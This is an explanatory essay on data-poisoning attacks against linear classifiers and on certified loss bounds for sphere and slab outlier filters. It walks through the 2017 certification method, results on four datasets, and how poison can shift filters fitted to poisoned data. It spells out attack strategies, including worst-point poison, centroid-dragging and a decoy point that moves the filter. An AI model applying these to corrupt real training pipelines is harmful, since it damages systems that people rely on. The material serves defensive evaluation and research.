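# Certified Loss Bounds for Outlier-Removal Defenses, and Their Failure When the Filter Is Fitted to Poisoned Data

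## Data poisoning, outlier filters and certified bounds

Data poisoning means adding malicious examples to a model's training data so that the trained model performs badly. Attackers can do this because many models learn from data that outsiders supply. Developers scrape text and images from the web, and spam detectors learn from the mail that people send. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes an attack on SpamBayes, an email classifier. The attacker sends spam containing many words from ordinary correspondence. The classifier learns to associate those words with spam and then gives legitimate mail higher spam scores.

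One precaution is to look for odd examples and discard them before training. A rule that does this is a filter, also called a "data sanitization defense" or "anomaly detector". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions an early filter that drops any example whose inclusion lowers the model's accuracy. Later filters use clustering or outlier detection.

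Researchers had mostly tested outlier filters by trying some attacks and reporting the damage. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) instead computed an approximate upper limit on the damage that any attack could do to a classifier trained after outlier removal. Its strongest limits applied to filters that use the true center of each class of data, which no real defender knows. It also found that filters can be much weaker when they estimate those centers from poisoned data.

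### The game between attacker and defender

The 2017 paper sets up the problem as a game.

1. The defender's data source yields n clean examples, each an independent draw from a distribution p*. Together they form the clean training set D_c.
2. The attacker looks at D_c and adds εn examples, the poisoned set D_p.
3. The defender receives the two sets mixed together, filters the mixture, trains a classifier on what is left, and incurs whatever loss that classifier has on fresh examples from p*.

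The attacker wants the final loss to be high and the defender wants it low. The poison fraction ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean points. So ε = 0.3 means 30 poisoned points are added for every 100 clean ones, making up about 23% of the combined training set.

The attacker can add examples but cannot alter existing ones. Steinhardt and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that systems constantly take in new reviews and user feedback, whereas changing stored data would require a break-in. The attacker can also choose both the features and the label of each added point, which some real attackers cannot do. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware databases, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus software assigns the label.

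The attacker also knows all of D_c, the filter and the training procedure. This assumption is generous to the attacker, as Steinhardt, Koh and Liang concede in the 2017 paper. The argument for it goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a cryptographic system should not rely on secrecy about its own workings. A determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details anyway. The assumption also makes upper limits more general, because a limit that holds against an attacker who knows everything also holds against every attacker who knows less. The same researchers' follow-up, *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2021), lets the attacker see the test set too, though it also reports strong attacks without that knowledge.

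Papers still commonly assume that the attacker has full knowledge. *TraceGuard* (2026) proposes a poison filter for multimodal data and considers an attacker who knows that filter completely. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), the attacker knows the data and the model but not the defense. Assuming a less informed attacker suits the paper's aim of showing that defenses fail, because a defense is weaker if an attacker can beat it without full knowledge.

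The attacks in this game, known as indiscriminate or availability attacks, aim to raise overall error. Steinhardt and colleagues compare them to denial of service. Targeted attacks try to get a few chosen examples misclassified, and backdoor attacks plant a trigger that changes the prediction whenever it appears in an input. Steinhardt and colleagues study indiscriminate attacks because these compromise the whole model and interfere with basic statistical properties of learning. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make the same choice for much the same reason, but grant that targeted attacks may be closer to what real attackers want.

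That concession matters because average loss can be low even when a targeted attack succeeds. If an attacker wants one particular email out of 1,000 test emails misread, success changes the error rate by a tenth of a percentage point. Vassilev and colleagues point out that availability attacks are easier to notice because they show up in ordinary accuracy figures.

### Hinge loss and 0-1 error

The classifier in the 2017 experiments is a linear support vector machine. Each example is a list of d numbers, x, with a label y of +1 or −1. The model is a list of d weights, θ. To classify x, the machine multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results to get a score ⟨θ, x⟩, and predicts the sign of the score. The margin, y⟨θ, x⟩, is positive when the prediction is right and grows as the score moves further to the correct side of zero.

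The 0-1 error is the share of examples that the model gets wrong. Training does not minimize it directly, because it jumps from 0 to 1 and is hard to optimize. Training minimizes the hinge loss instead, which for one example is max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩), while keeping the weights from growing too large. (Some versions, including the one in Suya and colleagues, add a constant to the score.)

Take a model with two weights, θ = (2, −1), and three examples:

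| x | Label y | Margin | Hinge loss | 0-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | +1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.6) | +1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | −1 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The average hinge loss is about 1.03 and the 0-1 error is one third. The model classifies the second example correctly, but the example still has positive hinge loss because its margin is below 1. Any misclassified example has a margin of zero or less, so its hinge loss is at least 1. Average hinge loss is therefore never below the 0-1 error, and an upper bound on it is also an upper bound on the error rate, though often a loose one.

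Hinge loss also has no upper limit. If the third example moves ten times further out, to (10, 5), its loss rises from 2.5 to 16. Since training minimizes the total loss, one distant mislabeled point can outweigh many ordinary ones. Steinhardt and colleagues note that without a filter, even a single poisoned point can sometimes change the model arbitrarily.

### Sphere and slab filters

A filter's feasible set, F, is the set of labeled points that it lets through. The defender trains only on the points in D_c and D_p that are also in F. Whether a point passes depends partly on its label, so an image of a digit might pass with the label "7" and fail with the label "1".

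The two filters at the center of the 2017 paper both work from class centroids, a centroid being the mean feature vector of one class. Write μ for the centroid of the class that a point's label puts it in, and μ′ for the centroid of the other class. The sphere filter keeps a point if

‖x − μ‖ ≤ r,

that is, if its straight-line distance from its own centroid is at most r. Koh and colleagues call this the L2 defense. The slab filter keeps a point if

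|⟨x − μ, μ − μ′⟩| ≤ s.

This second formula measures how far the point lies from its centroid only along the line joining the two centroids. The thresholds r and s can differ between the classes.

In a two-dimensional example, the negative centroid is at (0, 0), the positive centroid is at (4, 0), r = 3 and s = 8. For points labeled positive, the sphere is a disc of radius 3 around (4, 0), and the slab is a vertical strip from 2 to 6 on the horizontal axis. The slab formula multiplies horizontal distance from (4, 0) by 4, the gap between the centroids, so s = 8 allows 2 units either way. A defender who uses both filters keeps the disc with its left and right edges cut off.

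Three points, all labeled positive, show how the two filters differ. The point (1.5, 0) is 2.5 from its centroid, so the sphere filter keeps it, but it lies outside the strip, so the slab filter removes it. An attacker would like to add this sort of point because it puts a positive label in the negative class's region. The point (4, 5) lies in the strip but outside the disc, so the slab filter keeps it and the sphere filter removes it. The point (4, 2.5) passes both filters.

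Real data have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the slab restricts only one of them. The sphere restricts all of them but treats every direction alike, whether or not it helps tell the classes apart, so Steinhardt and colleagues combine the two. Both filters also discard honest data. In the paper's illustration, the thresholds sit at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each filter rejects the most outlying 30% of honest examples.

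### Fixed, oracle and data-dependent filters

Filters differ in how the centroids and thresholds in these formulas are chosen. A filter is *fixed* if the poisoned points cannot change its feasible set F. An *oracle* filter is a fixed filter that uses true properties of the clean distribution p*, which a real defender does not know. A filter is *data-dependent* if the defender estimates its centroids, directions or thresholds from the clean and poisoned data together. To classify a filter, one can hold the clean data constant, replace the poisoned points with different ones, and check whether F changes.

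- **A list of licensed words.** The defender keeps only documents whose words all appear on a list drawn up beforehand. Steinhardt and colleagues take this example from Newell, Potharaju and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practicality of Integrity Attacks on Document-Level Sentiment Analysis*, a study of poisoning under realistic data cleaning. The filter is fixed, and nothing about it requires an oracle. If the defender instead compiled the list from the submitted documents, it would be data-dependent.
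- **True class centroids.** A sphere or slab filter built on the exact means of p*, with thresholds set independently of the poison, is an oracle filter.
- **Centroids of the submitted data.** The defender averages everything that arrives under each label, poisoned points included. This is data-dependent, and it is what a defender with no other source of information would do. All five filters in Koh and colleagues are of this kind.

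The same test applies to mixed cases. A sphere filter with true centroids is still data-dependent if the defender sets its radius at the 70th percentile of distances in the submitted data, because the attacker can shift that percentile. If the defender computes the centroids from an older batch that the attacker never touched, the filter is fixed but is not an oracle, because a finite sample only approximates the true means.

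Nobody can deploy an oracle filter, because it requires knowing the true centroids. Steinhardt and colleagues study it as a benchmark because if an attacker can seriously harm even a defender with that knowledge, real defenders should worry. Good results for an oracle, however, do not show how well a filter with estimated centroids will perform.

An attacker can defeat a filter by adding poisoned points that shift its centroids or thresholds until the feasible set F includes points it would otherwise have excluded. The attacker can also leave F nearly unchanged and do the damage with poisoned points inside it. Only this second attack can work against a fixed filter.

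### What a certificate adds to testing

Suppose a defender tries ten known attacks on a filter and none raises the error above 5%. This shows only that the worst possible attack does at least as much damage as the strongest of the ten. An untested attack might do far more, and the range of possible attacks is nearly limitless. Something like this has happened repeatedly with evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters inputs to a trained model. Vassilev and colleagues describe published defenses that withstood weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, including 13 that a single team circumvented.

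A certificate is a computed upper bound on the loss under every attack that the stated assumptions allow. For a given dataset, filter and poison fraction, the method of Steinhardt and colleagues computes a single bound meant to hold for every choice of D_p. It also produces a candidate attack, so a reader can judge how loose the bound is by comparing it with the loss that attack causes. Earlier theory on learning from corrupted data also provided guarantees, but they applied to specific algorithms and focused more on asymptotic performance than on usable figures for a particular dataset.

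The bound is approximate because it assumes that loss on the clean training data is close to loss on fresh data, and that discarding outliers does not change the clean data much. Computing it also requires the clean data, separate from any poison, which a defender under attack does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore present the bound as a tool for assessing a defense's design on known datasets, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

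### The four datasets

Four binary classification tasks recur in this work. The sizes and error rates below come from the 2017 paper, and the last column applies a poison fraction of 3% to each training set.

| Dataset | Task | Clean training examples | Features | Error without poison | Poisoned points at ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten 1s against 7s | 13,007 | 784 | about 1% | 390 |
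| Dogfish | Photographs of dogs against fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | about 1% | 54 |
| Enron | Spam against ordinary email | 4,137 | 5,166 | 3% | 124 |
| IMDB | Positive against negative film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% | 750 |

The MNIST features are pixel values. For Dogfish, they are the outputs of Inception-v3, an image-recognition network that turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers. The two text datasets have one feature per distinct word, so a valid poisoned point must consist of whole numbers. For the image data, Steinhardt and colleagues let the attacker use any real values. This makes the upper bound conservative, but some of the attack points may not correspond to possible images.

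Even without a filter, some datasets are much easier to poison than others. Suya and colleagues ran the leading attacks on undefended linear support vector machines at ε = 0.03. The best attack raised test error by less than 4 percentage points on MNIST-1-7, by about 9 on Dogfish and by more than 30 on Enron. These figures are only lower bounds on the damage an optimal attack could do, but the paper's theory explains much of the pattern. Datasets are harder to poison when their classes are far apart, each class has little spread, and the attacker has a small set of points to choose from. Better features can separate the classes and reduce their spread, while a filter limits the points the attacker can use.

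## How the loss bound works when the filter is fixed

A defender with a fixed filter wants to know the highest loss on fresh data that any attack could cause. Computing this directly is generally intractable. On MNIST-1-7 at ε = 0.3, the attacker chooses 3,902 points with 784 features each, about three million numbers, and the only way to score one choice exactly is to train a classifier on it. This is a bilevel problem, in which the outer problem is to find the most damaging poison and the inner problem is to find the model the defender would learn from each candidate. Steinhardt and colleagues replace it with a problem that a computer can solve.

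### From test loss to the minimax loss

Let θ̂ be the defender's final model, and let L(θ; S) be the total hinge loss of a model θ on a set of examples S. The derivation has three steps, numbered here as in the 2017 paper.

- Step (i) replaces the average loss on fresh examples with the average loss on the clean training set, L(θ̂; D_c)/n. This is an approximation.
- Step (ii) adds the loss on the poisoned points, which gives L(θ̂; D_c ∪ D_p)/n. Hinge loss is never negative, so the total cannot fall. This step is an exact inequality.
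- Step (iii) assumes that the defender keeps every clean point and that the attacker places every poisoned point inside the feasible set F, so the defender trains on all of D_c ∪ D_p. This is another approximation.

Step (i) would fail if an attacker could make the classifier overfit, so that it did well on D_c and badly on everything else. The attacker sees D_c before choosing the poison, so it is not enough for the two losses to agree on one model picked in advance. They must agree on every model the defender might learn. Steinhardt and colleagues arrange this by limiting the length of the weight vector to some radius ρ, and they rely on a 2009 theorem by Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari. If no example has a feature vector longer than R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the two losses differ, for every permitted model, by at most

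ρR (√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))).

This allowance can be large compared with the bounds themselves. An example has zero hinge loss only if its margin is at least 1, which requires ρR to be at least 1. Even at that minimum, with δ = 0.05, the allowance is 0.028 on MNIST-1-7 and 0.076 on Dogfish, which has far fewer examples. The bounds reported for these datasets, 0.07 and 0.10, do not include it. Theorems of this type usually overstate the real difference, so the reported figures may well be accurate, but they are not strict guarantees. Dogfish is the more worrying case because it also has about as many features as training examples, which Koh and colleagues note could give an attacker some overfitting to exploit.

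Step (ii) can make the bound too high but never too low. If the final model fits the poisoned points well, they add almost nothing to the total loss, so this step barely raises the bound. If the model fits them badly, the total is large even though the model may work well on clean data. Koh and colleagues explain that this is likely when ε is small. Training can then minimize the total loss by fitting the clean examples and leaving a few poisoned points with high loss.

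Step (iii) is harder to assess. With a fixed filter, the attacker gains nothing from points outside F, since the defender discards them. But a real defender also discards the clean points outside F, so the trained model may do badly on similar examples, which still appear in fresh data. With the thresholds in the paper's illustration, these points make up at least 30% of the honest data. Steinhardt and colleagues found that training with and without them seemed to give similar results. They could not prove that it always would, and they concede that the difference could in theory be a source of vulnerability. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, asked them for more reassurance on this point.

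Granting the three steps, the worst case depends only on training loss. The defender trains by minimizing the total loss on D_c ∪ D_p, so θ̂ is the model with the lowest total. The attacker wants that lowest total to be as high as possible. The result is the minimax loss:

M = max over D_p ⊆ F of min over θ of L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)/n.

The formula divides the total loss on (1 + ε)n points by n, so M is 1 + ε times the average loss on the combined data. At ε = 0.3, an average loss of 0.077 gives M = 0.10.

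### Letting the attacker move second

In the definition of M, the attacker commits to a poisoned set and the defender then finds the best model for it. Now reverse the order, so that the defender commits to a model and the attacker responds. Moving second can only help the attacker, so the value of the reversed game is at least M:

M ≤ min over θ of max over D_p ⊆ F of L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)/n.

The reversed game is much easier to solve. Once the model is fixed, each poisoned point adds its own loss to the total and has no effect on what the others add. The attacker does best by finding the feasible point with the highest loss and submitting it εn times. The three million numbers shrink to one point with 784 features and a label. Writing ℓ(θ; x, y) for the hinge loss on a single point, the attacker's best total against a given model is

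U(θ) = L(θ; D_c)/n + ε × max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y).

The first term is the clean loss, and the second is ε times the largest loss at any point in the feasible set F. The argument assumes that F stays fixed while the attacker places many points at one location, so it does not apply to filters fitted to the poisoned data.

Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.04 on 1,000 clean examples, and the worst point that the filter lets through has a loss of 0.2. At ε = 0.3, the attacker adds 300 copies of that point. The clean examples contribute 40 to the total loss and the poison contributes 60. Dividing the total by the number of clean examples gives 0.10, which matches the formula, 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2. M therefore cannot exceed 0.10, because this model's loss is at most 0.10 whatever the attacker submits, and training finds a model at least as good.

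Any model gives a valid bound this way, but some bounds are much tighter than others. The second row below shows the model from the example, and the other two show models invented for comparison.

| Model | Clean loss | Worst feasible loss | U at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to clean data only | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.63 |
| Slightly more cautious | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Very cautious | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.12 |

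The model that fits the clean data best gives the worst bound because its loss is very high at some point in F. Accepting an increase of 0.01 in clean loss removes most of that worst-case loss.

Suya and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for distributions instead of finite datasets. They use the model that is best on clean data and replace the worst feasible loss with a quantity based on the width of the attacker's permitted set along that model's weight vector. They acknowledge that this model may not give the tightest bound. The 2017 method searches for a model that gives a tighter one.

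### Finding the worst point

Hinge loss rises as the margin falls, so the worst feasible point is the one with the lowest margin. For a combined sphere and slab filter, Steinhardt and colleagues find it by solving this problem:

minimize y⟨θ, x⟩ subject to ‖x − μ‖² ≤ r² and |⟨x − μ, μ − μ′⟩| ≤ s.

This is a quadratic program, which standard software handles well. The algorithm solves it once for y = +1 and once for y = −1, then keeps the point with the higher loss.

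The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows how the filters limit the loss. Shifting it two units to the left puts the negative centroid at (−2, 0) and the positive centroid at (2, 0). To pass the filters, a point labeled positive must lie within 3 units of (2, 0) and have a horizontal coordinate between 0 and 4. For the model θ = (1, 0), which uses only the horizontal coordinate, the positive points with the highest loss have a horizontal coordinate of 0, which gives them a margin of 0 and a loss of 1. Without the slab, the attacker could use (−1, 0), which has a loss of 2.

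Now take θ = (1, 1), which gives the vertical coordinate equal weight. The worst positive point is about (0, −2.24), and its loss is 3.24. The slab doesn't limit vertical movement, so the attacker can move the point to the edge of the sphere. In this example, the second weight more than triples the worst feasible loss and doesn't help separate the two centroids, because they have the same vertical coordinate.

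### Algorithm 1

The search for the model with the lowest U is Algorithm 1 in the 2017 paper, and it builds an attack along the way. It starts with every weight at zero. At that point every example has a hinge loss of exactly 1, and U is 1 + ε. The algorithm then repeats four steps, εn times in all:

1. Find the worst feasible point for the current model.
2. Compute U for the current model, and record the lowest value found so far, U*.
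3. Change the weights in the direction that reduces the clean loss plus ε times the loss at the worst point.
4. Add the worst point to a candidate attack.

The algorithm outputs the bound U* and a set of εn poisoned points. On MNIST-1-7 at ε = 0.3, it runs for 3,902 rounds and solves at least one quadratic program per label in each round.

The third step uses a variant of regularized dual averaging, an alternative to gradient descent that often converges faster when the weight vector's length is limited. The algorithm adds up all the negative gradients so far and divides the sum by a number λ to get the new weights. If the weights would be longer than ρ, the algorithm increases λ until their length is ρ.

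In the two-dimensional example, suppose the current model gives positive weight to the vertical coordinate. The worst positive point is then near the bottom of the disc, and the update lowers the vertical weight. If the weight drops below zero, the worst positive point moves to the top of the disc, and the next update raises the weight again. The vertical weight settles near zero, and the candidate attack has points at both the top and the bottom.

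### Regret and Proposition 1

U* is an upper bound on M, but a reader also needs to know how loose it is. Proposition 1 in the 2017 paper answers this by bounding M from both sides. If D_p is the candidate attack and θ̂ is the model trained on D_c ∪ D_p, then

L(θ̂; D_c ∪ D_p)/n ≤ M ≤ U*,

and the distance between the two ends is at most the algorithm's average regret.

In online learning, a learner picks a model in each round and then incurs a loss that may change from round to round. The learner's regret is its total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best over the same rounds. Average regret is regret divided by the number of rounds.

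The proof applies the definition of regret to Algorithm 1. Each round's loss is the clean loss plus ε times the loss at that round's worst point. For the current model this equals U, so the learner's average loss is at least U*, the smallest value of U across the rounds. For a single model used throughout, the average loss is the clean loss plus 1/n times the total loss on the candidate attack. The model that minimizes this average is the one the defender would learn after receiving the attack. Average regret is therefore at least U* minus the training loss that the attack causes.

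Steinhardt and colleagues use online learning theory to show that, with a suitable step size, the upper limit on Algorithm 1's average regret after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The limit falls faster, roughly as log(T)/T, if λ has to keep growing to hold the weights within ρ. If U* is 0.10 and average regret is 0.01, the candidate attack causes a training loss of at least 0.09, so M lies between 0.09 and 0.10. Training on the candidate attack gives the actual gap between its loss and U*, so there is no need to rely on the theoretical rate.

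In the two-dimensional example, the gap is zero. Assume that every clean positive has a horizontal coordinate of at least 1, every clean negative has one of at most −1, and no clean point is more than 2 units above or below the axis. The model θ = (1, 0) then has a clean loss of zero and a worst feasible loss of 1, so at ε = 0.3 its U is 0.3. Suppose the attacker puts half the poison at (0, 2.24) and half at (0, −2.24), all labeled positive. Any weight that raises the model's score on one half lowers it equally on the other, so no model can get the average loss on these points below 1. The attack therefore forces a training loss of 0.3, which equals the upper bound, so M must also be 0.3.

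The left-hand inequality holds because M is a maximum over all feasible poisoned sets, with each set scored by the loss of the best model for it. The candidate attack is one of those sets, so the loss it causes cannot exceed M. A reviewer of Steinhardt and colleagues initially doubted the inequality because M is also the loss at a saddle point, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone, and the algorithm's poisoned set is usually not part of such a pair. The reviewer accepted the inequality after reading the authors' response and attributed the confusion to notation, since D_p stood both for the variable in the maximum and for the algorithm's output.

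The same reviewer asked why the attack uses the points from the first εn rounds, rather than running the algorithm until it converges and submitting the final point εn times. Repeating the final point can fail. In the example, if all the poison sits at (0, −2.24), the model θ = (2, −0.45) fits it and every clean point with zero loss. The proof of Proposition 1 needs the whole sequence because points from different rounds rule out different low-loss models. Early rounds may still be a poor source of points, and the version of the algorithm in Koh and colleagues runs for a number of rounds before it starts collecting them.

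Proposition 1 applies only to M and does not cover the errors introduced by steps (i) and (iii). An attack that nearly reaches M also may not raise test loss by much, because the poisoned points themselves can account for most of the training loss.

### Results on image data

Steinhardt and colleagues first ran the method on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, with an oracle filter that combined the sphere and the slab. At ε = 0.3, the certified bound on hinge loss was 0.07 on MNIST-1-7 and 0.10 on Dogfish. Because hinge loss is never below the 0-1 error, these bounds also limit the classifier's error rate to 7% and 10%. Without poison, the test hinge losses were 0.03 and 0.05.

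The candidate attacks came close to the bounds on training loss, as expected from Proposition 1. The trained models also fitted the poisoned points almost perfectly except at small ε, so step (ii) added little slack and the loss on the clean data was itself close to the bound. The paper's explanation is that any point able to pass these filters is easy to fit without doing much harm to the rest of the model. Training fits the poisoned points once there are enough of them to make it worthwhile.

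None of the attacks tested pushed the test error above 4% on either dataset, for any ε up to 0.3. The certified figures are higher partly because hinge loss also counts correctly classified examples whose margin is below 1. Two simpler attacks did less damage than the paper's own candidate attack. One adds copies of clean points with the label reversed, provided the copies pass the filter, and this seemed too weak. The other starts with some poisoned points and moves them step by step in whatever direction raises the test loss, but it seemed to get stuck at local optima. A defender who had tested only these two would have underestimated the possible damage.

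On MNIST-1-7, the candidate attack put nearly all its points close to a single location on the boundary of F, although it could have spread them out. They all had the negative label.

### Results on text data

The outcome on Enron and IMDB was quite different. On IMDB, adding 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though every poisoned point had to pass an oracle filter. This increase was measured under a particular attack, so it depends on the classifier but not on whether the upper bound is tight. The reviewer who had questioned Proposition 1 also pointed out that Steinhardt and colleagues' attack targets one type of model with one loss function, and that another model trained on the same reviews might hold up better.

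The method was also less precise on text, with a large gap between the upper bound and the loss that the attacks caused. Much of this gap comes from requiring word features to be whole numbers, which makes finding the worst point an integer quadratic program that can take far longer to solve. For the upper bound, Steinhardt and colleagues dropped this requirement and let the attacker use fractions of words. The bound remains valid because the attacker only gains options, but it may be higher than the loss any real document could cause.

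Having to use whole numbers made the attacks weaker. For Enron, the researchers searched for good whole-number points with Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, but the search was not guaranteed to find the best ones. IMDB was too large even for this approximate search, so they took fractional points and randomly rounded each feature up or down, with probabilities that kept its average the same. For instance, 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise.

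Random rounding tends to push points outward, as Koh and colleagues explain. A feature with value 0.01 adds 0.0001 to a point's squared length. Rounding turns it into 1 about once in a hundred times, so on average it then adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. A point with 10,000 such features and nothing else has a length of 1 before rounding and about 10 afterwards. The sphere filter would catch many of the rounded points. The 2017 attack allowed for this by using a tighter radius when it searched for fractional points, which ruled out some of the most damaging positions. The true worst case on text lies somewhere between the loss the attack achieved and the upper bound, and for Enron and IMDB the upper bound was too high to certify that the filter protects them.

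High dimension also helps explain why the attacks did so well. Most words in a film review have little to do with whether the review is favorable. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that these irrelevant features enlarge F without moving the classes further apart. The vertical coordinate in the two-dimensional example is one such feature, and IMDB has tens of thousands. Honest reviews vary along all of these features, so the sphere needs a large radius to include them. The attacker can then place poisoned points at that full radius in whichever direction does the most harm.

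Suya and colleagues used two ratios to measure the properties that their theory links to vulnerability. The first is the distance between the two class means divided by the spread within the classes, and the second is the same distance divided by the width of the attacker's permitted set. They measured all of these along the weight vector of a model trained on clean data. Models with lower ratios should be easier to attack.

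| Dataset | Class distance ÷ spread | Class distance ÷ width of permitted set |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7, no filter | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Dogfish, no filter | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron, no filter | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, sphere and slab filters | 1.18 | 0.11 |

On Enron, the filters shrank the feasible set to about a tenth of its width but did not change the distance between the classes or their spread. The filters helped only a little at ε = 0.03, where poisoning raised the test error from 2.9% to 34.8% without them and from 3.2% to 28.8% with them. The researchers caution that they have shown only a correlation across a handful of datasets, not that these properties cause the differences. Still, the pattern fits the formula for U. A filter can lower the worst feasible loss, but if the classes overlap, a model with low loss on every feasible point may have to do badly on clean data.

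### Why the loss must be convex

The bound applies to classifiers trained with a convex loss. A loss is convex if a weighted average of two models never has a higher loss than the same weighted average of their losses. Hinge loss and the logistic loss used in logistic regression are convex, but the loss of a neural network generally is not.

The inequality M ≤ U(θ) holds even without convexity, because moving second helps the attacker under any loss function. However, M may not describe the model the defender trains, because it is defined for the model with the lowest total loss. With a convex loss, a training procedure that keeps moving downhill will approach that minimum. A neural network's loss can have many local minima, and training may stop at a bad one. Suppose M is 0.05 for some network, but an attacker steers training to a local minimum where the loss is 0.4. The defender's loss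 would then be eight times M, even if M was calculated correctly. For this reason, Steinhardt and colleagues regard their upper bounds as invalid for non-convex losses, although the method might still produce useful attacks.

Convexity also allows Algorithm 1 to work. If ℓ is convex in the weights, then so is U, and the algorithm can move U toward its minimum and close the gap in Proposition 1. The feasible set does not need to be convex. It could even be a set of discrete points, as long as there is an efficient way to find the worst one.

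Neural networks are difficult for attackers too. Koh and colleagues observe that an attack designed for one random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training, might fail with another. But a single poisoned point might leave the defender's model stuck in a very poor local minimum.

Some later certification methods follow the training steps, so they don't need to assume that training finds the best model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds the set of weights that a model could have reached under any permitted change to the data. The method applies to neural networks, but its overestimates of this set can build up from step to step until the bounds are too wide to be useful. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids these overestimates by writing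 the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem, whose solution is the worst possible attack. This takes so much computation that the paper demonstrates exact certificates only on small, linear models.

Both methods certify a single training run with known starting weights and example order, whereas the 2017 bound covers any procedure that reaches the minimum. The exact method also needs a limit on where poisoned points can lie. When the attacker may substitute arbitrary examples, the substitutes must come from a bounded region that does not depend on the examples they replace, much as the 2017 bound requires a fixed F.

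## How poisoned points move a filter fitted to them

When a defender has to estimate the class centroids from the submitted data, each poisoned point adds its own loss to the training total and also pulls the centroid of its class toward itself. This shift changes which points the filter removes.

Steinhardt and colleagues analyze this defender in the second half of the 2017 paper. In their formulas, the defender recomputes the centroids from the clean and poisoned data together but keeps the thresholds r and s constant. The sphere can therefore move but not change size. The slab can move, rotate and change width, because its width depends on both s and the distance between the two centroids.

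### How far a centroid can move

Suppose one class makes up a share p of the clean data, so that it has pn clean points with mean μ. The attacker adds εn points with that class's label, all at a single location x. The defender averages everything that carries the label and gets

μ̂ = (pμ + εx)/(p + ε).

The estimated centroid μ̂ lies a fraction α = ε/(p + ε) of the way from μ to x. The poison is now only (1 − α)‖x − μ‖ from the centroid, and the sphere filter keeps it if that distance is at most r. Measured from the true centroid, the limit is

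‖x − μ‖ ≤ r/(1 − α) = r(1 + ε/p).

For two equally common classes, p is 0.5 and the limits are as follows.

| Poison fraction ε | Fraction α | Largest centroid shift | Farthest poison that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.057 | 0.06r | 1.06r |
| 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.10r | 1.10r |
| 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.60r | 1.60r |

Spreading the poison over several locations does not move the centroid any further. The shift is always ε/p times the distance from μ̂ to the average of the poisoned points. If every poisoned point is within r of μ̂, then so is their average, and the shift therefore cannot exceed εr/p.

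Poison moves the centroid of a rare class more easily than that of a common one. Only 30% of the Enron training emails are spam. At ε = 0.03, an attacker who labels all the poison as spam can place it up to 1.10r from the true spam centroid, while one who labels it all as ordinary mail can place it only up to 1.04r from the true centroid of ordinary mail.

All of this assumes that every poisoned point passes the filter. That assumption does not limit the attacker when the filter is fixed, because discarded points have no effect. When the filter is refitted, however, a discarded point can still be useful. If a class has 500 clean examples and the attacker adds one point at a distance of 1,002r from their centroid, the defender includes that point when recomputing the centroid, which moves by 2r, and only then discards it. The attacker can then place the rest of the poison anywhere inside the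 displaced sphere. Steinhardt and colleagues require all the poison to pass the filter fitted to it, so their analysis of data-dependent filters does not cover this attack. If features have a limited range, as pixel values do, the defender can restrict the attack by enforcing that range.

### Earlier attacks on anomaly detectors

Security researchers knew before 2017 that an attacker could shift a centroid with poisoned data. Steinhardt and colleagues trace the study of poisoned classifiers to *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012), which says that researchers had previously studied poisoning only for simple anomaly detectors. In that earlier work, the attacker's target was the detector itself. A network operator would train it on ordinary traffic, and the attacker wanted a later intrusion to look ordinary.

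Kloft and Laskov (2010) analyzed the closest precedent in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, a detector that keeps a running average of past traffic and raises an alarm at any point farther than r from that average. This makes it a sphere filter for a single class. The operator updates the average after every new data point because traffic patterns change, so an attacker can influence it by sending traffic. The attacker's best move is to send a point exactly r from the current average, in the direction of the intrusion to be hidden. The average moves a little, and the attacker repeats the step from its new position.

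How quickly this works depends on how much weight the detector gives old data. Suppose it starts with n points and the attacker sends all the traffic from then on. If the detector never discounts old points, i poisoned points can shift its centroid by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so a shift of three radii takes about 19n points. Nelson and Joseph obtained a result of this type in 2006 that seemed reassuring, but such a detector also adapts poorly to legitimate changes. Kloft and Laskov showed that if the detector instead keeps the total weight at n points, by discounting the old average slightly with each update, the shift is i/n radii, so three radii take only 3n points.

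An attacker who supplies only part of the traffic is much more limited. If a share ν of incoming points is poisoned, the expected shift never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. In the 2017 setting, the poisoned class has ν = ε/(p + ε), so the cap is ε/p radii, as in the table above. The two results agree because in both settings each poisoned point pulls the centroid forward by up to r, clean points pull it back in proportion to how far it has moved, and the centroid stops where these pulls are equal.

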